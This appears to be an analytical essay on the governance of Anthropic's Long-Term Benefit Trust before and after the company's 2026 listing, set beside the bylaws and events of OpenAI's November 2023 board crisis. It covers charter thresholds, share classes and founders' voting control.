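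Another charter clause, added by March 2025, limited the Trust's power. Under it, certain matters could need the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors in office. Three directors are only 60% of a board of five, so even if the Trust elected three, they could not settle those matters without at least one of the other two. The matters were listed in an Investors' Rights Agreement that was then private, so outsiders could not tell whether they included decisions as important as dismissing the chief executive. According to loops, the clause was no longer in the charter by October 2026, although the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

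### The clause that seemed to rule out an override

One clause did not fit the idea that stockholders could override the Trust by reaching the threshold. Stein-Perlman read Article IV to mean that the Class T shares would exist forever unless the Trust itself chose to convert them into another kind of stock, and that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while they existed. Stein-Perlman called this interpretation "crazy", suspected a misunderstanding, and set it aside.

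The protective clause in Article IV also seemed to close a serious gap. Article VIII sets the number of directors and who elects them, and the special votes did not cover it. Anthropic might have enlarged the board from five seats to nine, for instance, and let other stockholders elect the four new directors, leaving the Trust with three seats but no majority. Stein-Perlman first thought this was a loophole, then decided that the protective clause prevented it. If the clause blocked that change, it should also have stopped stockholders from stripping the Trust of its powers directly, even with 85% of the votes.

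The threshold may have replaced the Trust's consent, so that enough stockholders, with 75% of the board, could change Class T against the trustees' wishes. This fits Anthropic's public account of a failsafe, and some readers of the charter have understood the 85% figure this way. Alternatively, the threshold may have applied in addition to the Trust's consent, in which case a change needed the approval of the trustees, the stockholders and the board, and the charter contained no override.

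The second interpretation has more support. It matches Delaware's default class vote, which already gives the Trust a veto over amendments that would take away its directors. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" also suggests a vote to approve something the Trust itself wants to do with its shares.

A rule of this kind would still be useful, because it would protect the Trust's role from its own trustees. Suppose a chief executive persuaded the trustees that the Trust had outlived its purpose, and they agreed to turn the Class T shares into ordinary stock. Their consent might be enough unless the threshold also required most of the founders and investors to agree.

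Anthropic's own lawyers had described the stockholders' override as applying to the charter as well as to the Trust Agreement, which is a difficulty for this interpretation. Morley and colleagues helped to write both documents, so their account deserves a lot of weight. But the interpretation can be reconciled with their account. If stockholders could use the Trust Agreement to replace the trustees, the new trustees could then give whatever consent the charter required, so the override would affect the charter even though the charter doesn't mention it.

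### The charter of September 2026

Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026 to prepare for its stock market listing. Lichtenberg reported that one change, on September 17, merged every 1,000 Class T shares into one. This reduced the Trust's holding from 1,000 shares to one but didn't change anyone's power, because the single share elected the same directors as before.

loops found no stockholder override in this version. Class T could be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Stein-Perlman had thought this cumulative interpretation too strange to be right. loops therefore looked to the Trust Agreement for the override, and presumed that it would let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

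The inference is sound, but it does not establish that the charter's old percentages applied in the Trust Agreement. The agreement could have set 85%, or 60%, or required several classes to agree, and nothing in the charter would have shown which.

The Trust did not elect three of the directors. Common stockholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the holders of voting preferred stock chose Yasmin Razavi. If the 75% rule still applied, a board of seven needed six votes to amend the Class T provisions, so at least three of the Trust's four directors had to agree. But one of the Trust's seats was vacant. If the rule counted only the six directors in office, five votes were enough, including at least two from the Trust's three serving directors.

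The board could also influence who held a blocking minority. According to loops, a simple majority of directors could issue more of the stock already authorised by the charter. Some share issues, such as those for new employee option plans, would trigger existing investors' protection against dilution unless the investors' director approved. A board with a Trust-elected majority could help the Trust by issuing voting shares to sympathetic holders, though directors who did so mainly for that reason could expect a lawsuit.

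The terms of the Voting Agreement were also unknown. The charter's wording implied that the Trust was a party to it, and loops pointed out that it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had wondered in 2024 whether the agreement let anyone direct how the Class T shares were voted. If it did, an opponent could control the Trust's choices without reaching any threshold. Neither of them had evidence of such a term, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the trustees are independent.

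### Five days' notice

From July 2024, according to Stein-Perlman, the charter also required Anthropic to give the trustees five calendar days' notice of any deal that transferred at least half of the total voting power, so that they could step in. According to loops, the 2026 charter has similar requirements for the transfer of a majority of the shares and for the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model.

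The notice requirement for models addresses a danger that voting thresholds don't address. A company could leave every Class T right in place while transferring its most important technology to another firm. The Trust would keep its right to elect directors, but those directors would oversee much less. With notice, the trustees could ask their directors to oppose the transfer and replace any who refused.

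Five calendar days, which can include a weekend, gives the trustees little time to act. They have other jobs, and they would have to understand the deal, agree on a response and perhaps find a new director willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. A vacancy on the board or among the trustees would make this harder.

Stein-Perlman would have preferred a trigger of 2% of the voting power to one of 50%, but admitted not knowing how much that would cost the company. A 2% trigger could apply to many ordinary investments, and the trustees might learn to ignore the warnings. A 50% trigger has a more serious weakness, because a buyer might avoid it by collecting the votes in several smaller deals if the charter doesn't add related transfers together. A trigger between the two would catch a stockholder approaching the 15% or so needed to block a change on the general route, well before that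 stockholder controlled the company.

### The dispute over publishing the Trust Agreement

By late 2024, the Trust's right to elect directors was set out in a public document. Changing that right required broad agreement among stockholders, approval from three-quarters of the board, and probably the Trust's own consent. Stein-Perlman had looked for major faults in the charter and found none, but warned that someone without legal training could easily miss a well-hidden loophole and that a corporate lawyer should check it.

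But the charter could not protect the Trust from changes to the Trust Agreement. Stein-Perlman therefore expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from that agreement, which remained secret. His objection was fair even if the charter was well designed.

Stein-Perlman's requests became more modest over time. In the first post, Stein-Perlman called on Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes, and explain the Trust's current state, and suggested that an auditor might read the agreement and publish an impression of it. After studying the charter, Stein-Perlman still wanted prompt announcements of big changes, but would have accepted a trusted outsider reading the agreement under a confidentiality contract and saying publicly whether it raised serious concerns. Stein-Perlman did not consider the matter urgent, and mainly objected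 to Anthropic praising the Trust without giving people the means to judge it.

A confidential review would have answered the suspicion that the terms were embarrassingly weak, without Anthropic having to show investors every detail. But if the agreement changed a month later, the public would be relying on a review of terms no longer in force, so the promise to announce changes mattered as much as the review.

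loops made a broader argument in October 2026. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so the public has an interest in knowing who controls the company, and Anthropic should publish both the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement. loops thought the company should do so at once, but did not consider a delay of a month or two for the stock market filing to be especially bad.

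Investors also had reasons to want the document. On October 22, four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal report that also appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described an opaque trust with enormous influence and undisclosed rules. Anthropic's executives had recently been presenting the company's growth to public-market investors. The report said the Trust could block important decisions, though the Trust could do so only through the directors it elected. Stein-Perlman had worried that stockholders might control the Trust too easily. A buyer of shares might have the opposite worry, that stockholders could not control it at all, and both needed the Trust Agreement to find out.

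The filing settled the dispute more than two years after Stein-Perlman's first request. Rijo reported that Anthropic released an investors' rights agreement along with the Trust Agreement.

By then the old thresholds were nearly obsolete, because they relied on separate votes by Series A and other preferred stockholders, and investors' preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists. Lichtenberg counted five classes of common stock in the planned structure, including the Class F share that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the general vote. The listing therefore required a new rule for overriding the Trust, based on different voters.

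## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing: founders, employees and the Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Trust still elects most of the directors, but the founders now hold a majority of the votes on other matters through a single share with no claim on profits. If that share counts in a vote to override the Trust, the founders can block the override.

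### Five classes of stock

The new charter has five classes of common stock, and Anthropic sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and other stockholders | general matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | yes |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |
| F | the founders' company (one share) | general matters, with 50.1% of the vote | none |
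| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | nothing, unless the law requires a vote | same as Class A |
| T | the Trust (one share) | election and removal of the Trust's directors | none |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the public offering at about $81 billion, at $83 a share. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale at the same time. Amazon took no part in that sale, but its earlier investments left it with 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock. Google ended up with 13.4%. Neither Amazon nor Google has a say in who sits on Anthropic's board.

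Delaware's default class vote would still protect Class N against an amendment that worsened the class's own rights, for example by cutting its share of the profits. An amendment that ended the Trust's powers would not change those rights, so Amazon and Google would probably have no vote on it.

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, a right it has had since February 2026, and the general vote fills the other three. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock chose one of those three directors by themselves. The founders' share is now enough to decide all three elections, so outside investors have lost the only seat they could fill on their own.

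Stockholders still have no part in choosing the trustees. According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new members by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and can serve unlimited terms.

### The founders' share

The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are seven cofounders. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the filing leaves Mann out of the group, although he was at Anthropic from the start and the company considers it "still fair" to call him a cofounder.

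Many technology companies give their founders shares with ten or more votes each. The founders' portion of the vote shrinks when the company issues more stock, and usually when they sell shares. Class F instead carries a fixed percentage of the vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each one would carry half as much of the vote as before, and the LLC would still have 50.1%.

The founders' control therefore depends little on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so the founders' combined stake is roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculated that a co-founder could give away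 98% and keep a say over Class F.

Some charities may not control the votes on stock donated to them either. The exhibits to the filing include two irrevocable proxies, which are permanent authorisations to vote someone else's shares. Rijo reported that Dario Amodei votes the stock of two charities through these proxies.

Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. A share of just over half of the votes also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from some of the requirements for independent directors.

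The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Four founders who agree can direct the whole 50.1%. If there is no majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders divide 60 to 40 in favour, Class F also divides 60 to 40. The proposal then gets 60% overall, as it would if Class F did not exist.

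Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave first. If the LLC decides by a majority of its remaining members, two people could direct the majority of Anthropic's general vote when three founders are left. After Class F ends, Class A holders alone elect the three directors, and the Trust keeps its four seats. Class T has no expiry date.

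### What the founders can block and what they can pass

Without the founders, other stockholders can cast at most 49.9% of the general vote, which is less than a simple majority. If the founders vote in favour, Class A holders have to supply only the difference between the threshold and the founders' 50.1%. For a two-thirds vote, that difference is 16.6 percentage points (66.7 minus 50.1), or about 33% of Class A's 49.9 points.

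| Share of the general vote required | Class A support needed if the founders agree | If the founders are split | If the founders oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | none | more than 50% | impossible |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 66.7% | impossible |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | impossible |
| 85% | 70% | 85% | impossible |

These thresholds are worked examples, not Anthropic's present rule for changing the Trust. Because of Class F, the founders could meet a two-thirds requirement, normally a sign of broad agreement, even if two out of three public votes went against them. At 85%, they would need substantial support from outside the LLC.

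The founders' own Class A shares bring them closer to each threshold. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund together hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so Class A makes up at most two-thirds. The founders' 10% of the company is therefore roughly 15% of the Class A vote, which brings their total to about 57.6% of the general vote. They would need another 18% of Class A votes to reach two-thirds of the general vote, and another 55% to reach 85%. Their own votes will shrink as they give shares away, except where a proxy returns the votes to them.

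When a high threshold applies to all outstanding votes, investors who do not vote make it harder to reach. If holders of a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote, a proposal requiring 85% approval would need 87% of the Class A votes cast, even with the founders in favour. A proposal requiring two-thirds approval would need about 42%.

Sales of Class N shares can also change the figures, because the shares generally become Class A when their holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google, which have no vote on the Trust, sold all their shares, the buyers would have about 29% of the enlarged Class A vote, close to the 30% needed to block a proposal that needs 85% approval and has the founders' support.

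The founders' veto protects the Trust from some opponents. In 2024, one worry was that activist investors might buy enough shares to remove the Trust. An investor who bought every Class A share would now have 49.9% of the general vote and could not win even a simple majority against the founders. But the founders could also block changes the trustees want, such as a charter amendment giving them a fifth director, if the amendment needed a general vote.

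Delaware law requires only a simple majority for many large decisions. The founders alone can provide the stockholder approval for an ordinary charter amendment or, unless the charter sets a higher threshold, for giving up PBC status. But the board must propose either change first, and the Trust elects most of the board. The directors it elects can block the change if they vote together against proposing it.

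### The check on one of the Trust's seats

Anthropic says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its four directors. The exception is one designated seat, for which the trustees' choice may need further approval.

If the trustees pick a retired judge for that seat, for example, a committee of the board considers the choice. If the committee accepts, the judge joins the board. If it refuses, it can send the matter to the employees who hold Class E stock. The same check applies if the trustees later want to remove the judge without cause, meaning without misconduct or a similar ground. The trustees need nobody's approval for the other three seats.

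A majority of the seven-member board requires at least four directors. The Trust chooses three freely, the founders' vote decides three, and the designated director can settle any dispute between the two groups. The Trust does elect a majority of the board, as most descriptions of Anthropic say, but it has unrestricted control over only three seats.

If an ordinary majority of directors is enough to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the three directors elected by the general vote all support him, the trustees need all four of their own directors to vote for dismissal. If the designated director sides with Amodei, the vote fails four to three. The trustees could try to replace that director before another vote, but the committee could object and the employees could be asked to decide.

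The check is weaker when the seat is empty. Refusing the trustees' candidate does not by itself give the seat to someone the founders prefer, and a vacancy would leave three directors on each side. Blocking a removal helps the founders more because a director who already supports them keeps voting.

The committee's membership therefore matters. Boards normally appoint their own committees, so a united group of Trust-elected directors might be able to fill this one with people who would accept the trustees' decisions. If founders or their allies control the committee, they can at least force the trustees to win the staff's support.

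Anthropic excludes the co-founders from Class E, which stops them from voting on both sides of the check. Rijo reported that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This prevents a competitor's staff from voting in Anthropic's elections, but it also gives employees another reason not to leave for a rival.

Employees know far more about the company than ordinary public investors do, and many would notice if a safety process had broken down. They also work for managers whose future may depend on the vote. Any other Anthropic stock they own would lose value if the Trust's directors held back a profitable model. Employees won't necessarily side with either the founders or the trustees, so both have to persuade them.

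### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, and could overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

This is partly right about the board. The founders choose three directors, and a designated director who agrees with them gives them a fourth vote. If the committee and the employees then protect that director from removal, the founders' side can outvote the three remaining Trust directors on ordinary board matters for as long as the arrangement holds. The trustees would keep all their formal rights but lose control of the board.

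But this can happen only if the trustees elect somebody to the designated seat who later sides with the founders, there is no cause for removal, the committee objects, and the employees agree with the committee. Founders and employees cannot start this process whenever they like, and it gives them no power over the other three Trust directors. The word "overrule" implies a more general power of reversal.

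A vote to end the Trust's powers is a separate matter. Class F gives the founders a majority of the general vote, and employees who own Class A stock could add to it. On the rough figures above, the two groups would reach two-thirds of the general vote if employees controlled about 18% of Class A votes. To reach 85%, employees would need about 55% of Class A votes, which is a lot for them to hold in a company that has raised money from many private investors and sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares to the public.

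The claim would be true in a stronger sense if ending Class T were among the "limited matters" on which Class E votes. Employees would then have a formal part in that decision even if they owned no Class A shares. The designated seat alone does not establish that they have such a part.

Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The share structure supports this prediction more directly, because the Class A holders who would then control the general vote may have little in common. But the Trust's four directors would still have to act together, and one of them would still have some protection from the trustees if the employee check remains after the founders leave.

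Mowshowitz was less confident about what the Trust would do with that power, and described it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four serving trustees' backgrounds fit that description, since none of them has worked mainly in AI safety, the first kind of expertise Anthropic names when it describes the Trust. They may well learn what they need from others.

### Changing the Trust's powers after the listing

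Under Delaware's ordinary rules, the founders can now block any charter amendment that the board proposes if they vote together against it in the general vote. An amendment that takes away the Trust's right to elect directors also needs the Trust's consent, so the trustees can block it too.

A failsafe has to bypass the Trust's veto. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. According to the paper, Anthropic's model is preferable to OpenAI's, and this power is the key difference between them. KSL noted that the October filing also kept a way to end Class T.

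Together these make it likely that some form of override survived the listing. They do not show that the old rule kept its voting thresholds, because it relied on the votes of preferred stockholders, who have no separate class in the new structure. Anthropic could have replaced those votes in ways that look similar on paper but give control to very different people.

If the rule requires 85% of the general vote, including the founders' special Class F share, the founders would need the support of about 70% of Class A to override the Trust, and nobody could override it against their wishes. If the rule requires 85% of Class A alone, Class F would not count and public investors would have much more say. The founders, with roughly 15% of Class A, could then block an override only while they kept their shares. A rule requiring both votes would give the founders and public investors a veto each.

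| Illustrative rule for an override | Could the founders block it with Class F? | Class A support needed if the founders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the general vote | yes | 70% |
| 85% of Class A alone | no | 85% |
| Majority of the general vote and 85% of Class A | yes | 85% |

The third rule would protect the Trust best of the three, because it requires both the founders' consent and very broad support from everyone else. The first rule would protect the Trust from outsiders, but less well from the founders.

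The Trust Agreement needs its own amendment rule. The agreement is now public. Rijo listed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the filing, alongside five charter and bylaw documents. Rijo also described extensive redactions, but these are in the commercial contracts, where Anthropic hid details such as prices and revenue targets.

Morley and colleagues described a process in which the trustees and stockholders make changes together. If Anthropic has kept that process and now measures stockholder consent by the general vote, Class F makes the founders the Trust's main negotiating partner. The trustees and four founders could agree to lengthen the trustees' terms by a simple majority, even if every public investor objected, unless Class A had a separate vote.

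### Who agreed to the new structure

The public investors who bought shares in November never voted on Class F. Anthropic had planned to issue the share immediately before completing the offering, so buyers had to either accept the founders' control or not invest. After reading the September charter, loops had predicted that the founders' special votes would come in a later amendment, just before the listing closed.

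The ordinary majority that Delaware law requires therefore had to come from the existing voting stockholders, who were founders, employees and private investors. The higher thresholds for changing Class T would also have applied if Anthropic still had them and the new charter changed the provisions they protected.

The amendment probably needed the support of at least one director elected by the Trust. The Trust had chosen three of the six directors serving in early October, and the chief executive could break a tie only on matters in which he had no conflict of interest, according to loops. Dario Amodei had an obvious interest in a share that would give him and six others control of the general vote. Without his tie-break, the three directors not chosen by the Trust could not pass the amendment alone if all six voted, nor could they on a full board of seven.

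The trustees probably had to consent to part of it. Class E did not exist before the listing, so the employee vote on the designated seat must be new. That vote limits the Trust's right to elect and remove a director, so Delaware's default rule would require a class vote. Unless the earlier charter had provided for this, the Trust accepted a new limit on its power.

That could be rational. The trustees may have thought that founders protected from outside pressure would be better partners than a changing group of public investors. They may also have wanted the employees to settle a dispute before it split the company. But the change moved power towards the founders, who gained lasting control of the general vote while the Trust gained no seats.

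Anthropic says in the filing that the Trust is there to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", which is similar to the reasons it gave in 2023. Neither statement explains why that balance also required founders to control votes out of proportion to their stake. Insulation from outside shareholders is one reason, but it protects the founders' good and bad decisions equally.

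### Objections to the listing

Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, usually because they want to be able to replace managers who perform badly. Anthropic warned that holders of its Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

They bought the shares anyway, and the price closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the $83 offer price. Although Anthropic's structure was unusual, many newly listed companies have unequal votes. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Technology companies with two classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class lagged by 2.4 points. The founders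 of the most promising companies may be able to demand more control, so this does not show that unequal votes raise returns.

Some critics worried less about what investors lost than about who gained control. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepted that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits. But it argued that the structure would also leave decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group, and that neither buying shares nor paying for Claude would give anyone else much influence over them. The Trust is meant to address that concern, so the limit on its fourth seat also matters to people who don't own shares.

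Scholars questioned how anyone would know whether Anthropic was keeping to its purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts said the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would make Anthropic and OpenAI reconsider their safeguards.

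The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what PBC status can do. He argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's directors can weigh the public interest too. At Anthropic, a merger would normally need approval from both the board and a majority of the voting stock, so the founders could also block such an offer. But if the founders and most directors wanted to sell, public investors who cared about the mission could not outvote them.

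In a separate article, Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) wrote that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The listing added some by making lawsuits over the mission easier to bring. Stockholders in a private PBC need a 2% stake to sue, which would have been worth roughly $28 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed PBC, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 22,500 shares at the first Friday's closing price. Such cases remain hard to win, and a stockholder who sues may want more profit rather than more safety.

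Other writers asked who could stop the company when stopping was expensive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, raised the question three years after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

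Sharma's test is good because revenue affects Anthropic's funding as well as its share price. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the Trust's directors delayed a model and sales fell short, the company might lose money it had expected to spend on computing power. Google could make the delay more expensive in this way without needing any votes. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would put the funding at risk.

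Anthropic has some financial room for a delay. Zinner reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30. Its total commitments were around $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner also cautioned that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

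## OpenAI in November 2023: a simple majority and no formal override

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was responsible for guarding the company's mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the nonprofit's rules, a simple majority of the board could do this, and nobody outside the board could vote to reverse it. But the board came under pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and a supplier to the company. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and four days after the dismissal the board agreed to take Altman back.

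### What the bylaws required

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders. Its bylaws of January 4, 2016, made the directors its only members, and they stayed members only while they served on the board. The bylaws are public because the nonprofit attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed under a requirement that charities register with California's attorney general.

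| Decision | Who decides | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an officer, with or without cause | directors | majority of those present |
| Elect a director or set the size of the board | directors, acting as members | majority of those present |
| Remove a director, with or without cause | directors, acting as members | majority of those present |
| Amend the bylaws | directors, acting as members | majority of those present |

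OpenAI may have changed other parts of its bylaws before 2023, but the majority rule seems to have remained. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* relied on the 2016 text during the crisis. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, found that a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025.

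The board had six directors in November 2023. A meeting was valid only if a majority, at least four, attended, and if only four came, three votes were enough to dismiss an officer. Directors were entitled to 48 hours' notice, by phone or email, of a meeting.

The bylaws also let members act without a meeting or notice if enough of them signed a written consent. With six members, that meant four signatures, so four directors could remove the other two from the board in writing. The remaining four could then dismiss the chief executive in writing as well, because the board could act without a meeting if all its directors agreed. The board did not announce which procedure it used.

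The nonprofit's 2015 charter stated that it would have no members, yet the bylaws gave members the sole right to remove directors. If OpenAI had not corrected this contradiction by 2023, a director who lost a seat might have had grounds to contest the removal, but an officer would not, since the board could dismiss officers without the members.

### Investors without a vote

OpenAI added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money it could not get from donors. Investors bought a share of future profits, up to a cap, but had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit's board kept control. By November 2023, Microsoft owned 49% of the commercial arm, other investors and employees owned 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%, according to press reports cited in Oman Observer's *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*.

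The holders of 98% of OpenAI's commercial arm had no vote on who ran it, who sat on the nonprofit's board or what the bylaws said. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers an investment vehicle, warns investors on its first page that the duty to the mission comes before any duty to make a profit, and that the company "may never make a profit".

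OpenAI chose this structure deliberately, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) show how it put the nonprofit's charitable purposes first. The attorney general could act if directors misused the charity's assets, but had no general power to replace them over a decision investors disliked. Only the directors could have given investors a formal override, by amending the nonprofit's bylaws.

### The dismissal and the return

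Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the six directors, had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession, which made a majority against Altman possible without any change to the voting rule.

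Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it only to them because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned about them. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost the board chairmanship and quit the company the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures within hours, including that of the research director, Jakub Pachocki.

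Over the weekend the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Helen Toner, an independent director, replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He also recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The other directors were more open to this than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately.

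On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter in which they demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman, and warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised positions for everyone, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

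Mathews (2023) reported that venture capital firms also wanted Altman back and were exploring legal action against the board, since their stakes could become worthless if he stayed at Microsoft. Investors had valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* reported. The change became official on November 29.

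| Period | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Until November 17 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| New initial board | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman had left the board. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, as Altman and Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

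### Why a board that nobody could remove gave way

Once Altman and Brockman had left the board, four directors remained, and three votes made a majority. By Monday Sutskever had changed sides, but the three independent directors could still outvote him. They could lawfully have stayed in office and kept Altman out. Under the bylaws, only the directors could elect Taylor and Summers, so Altman's return was formally the board's own decision.

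The directors were free to refuse, but they risked losing the staff if they did. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reported that Murati later told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

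Employees who signed the letter could threaten to resign more credibly because they could move to Microsoft with the same colleagues and the same leader. Such threats are often bluffs, because people need their salaries and rarely find new jobs at the same moment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the company had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours. The American Bazaar reported his estimate that hiring Altman and the team could have cost nearly $25 billion.

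Microsoft could also have survived OpenAI's collapse better than the nonprofit could. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. If the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company that could do very little.

The board's position was weaker still because OpenAI depended on investors to fund its next models, although the press described them as weighing a lawsuit, not refusing to pay. Sutskever said at the trial, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." The staff probably mattered more than the investors in those four days. *OpenAI investors consider suing board after CEO's abrupt sacking*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, noted that venture capital firms usually hold board seats or votes in the companies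 they fund. They had neither at OpenAI, which left employees with more leverage.

Microsoft's pressure on the board continued after Altman returned. Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined in March 2024. According to GeekWire, he testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his views. The board was legally free to do so, but the new directors knew that ignoring Microsoft had been risky for the previous board.

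### The case for an orderly remedy

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI needed a formal override. Its investors had no lawful way to remove a board they had lost confidence in, so the dispute continued outside any formal process. The employees' letter worked like a vote, but nobody had decided in advance who could take part, how many signatures were enough or what would happen next. Employees had to sign in front of their colleagues and managers. With a stockholder failsafe like Anthropic's, the directors would at least have known whose support they needed.

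Suppose each percentage point of ownership in OpenAI's commercial arm had carried one vote. To reach an 85% override threshold, Microsoft, with 49 votes, would have needed 36 of the 49 held by other investors and employees, or about 73%. Since almost all the staff and many investors wanted Altman back, an override would probably have passed. The nonprofit, with two votes, would have needed allies with just over 13 more to block it.

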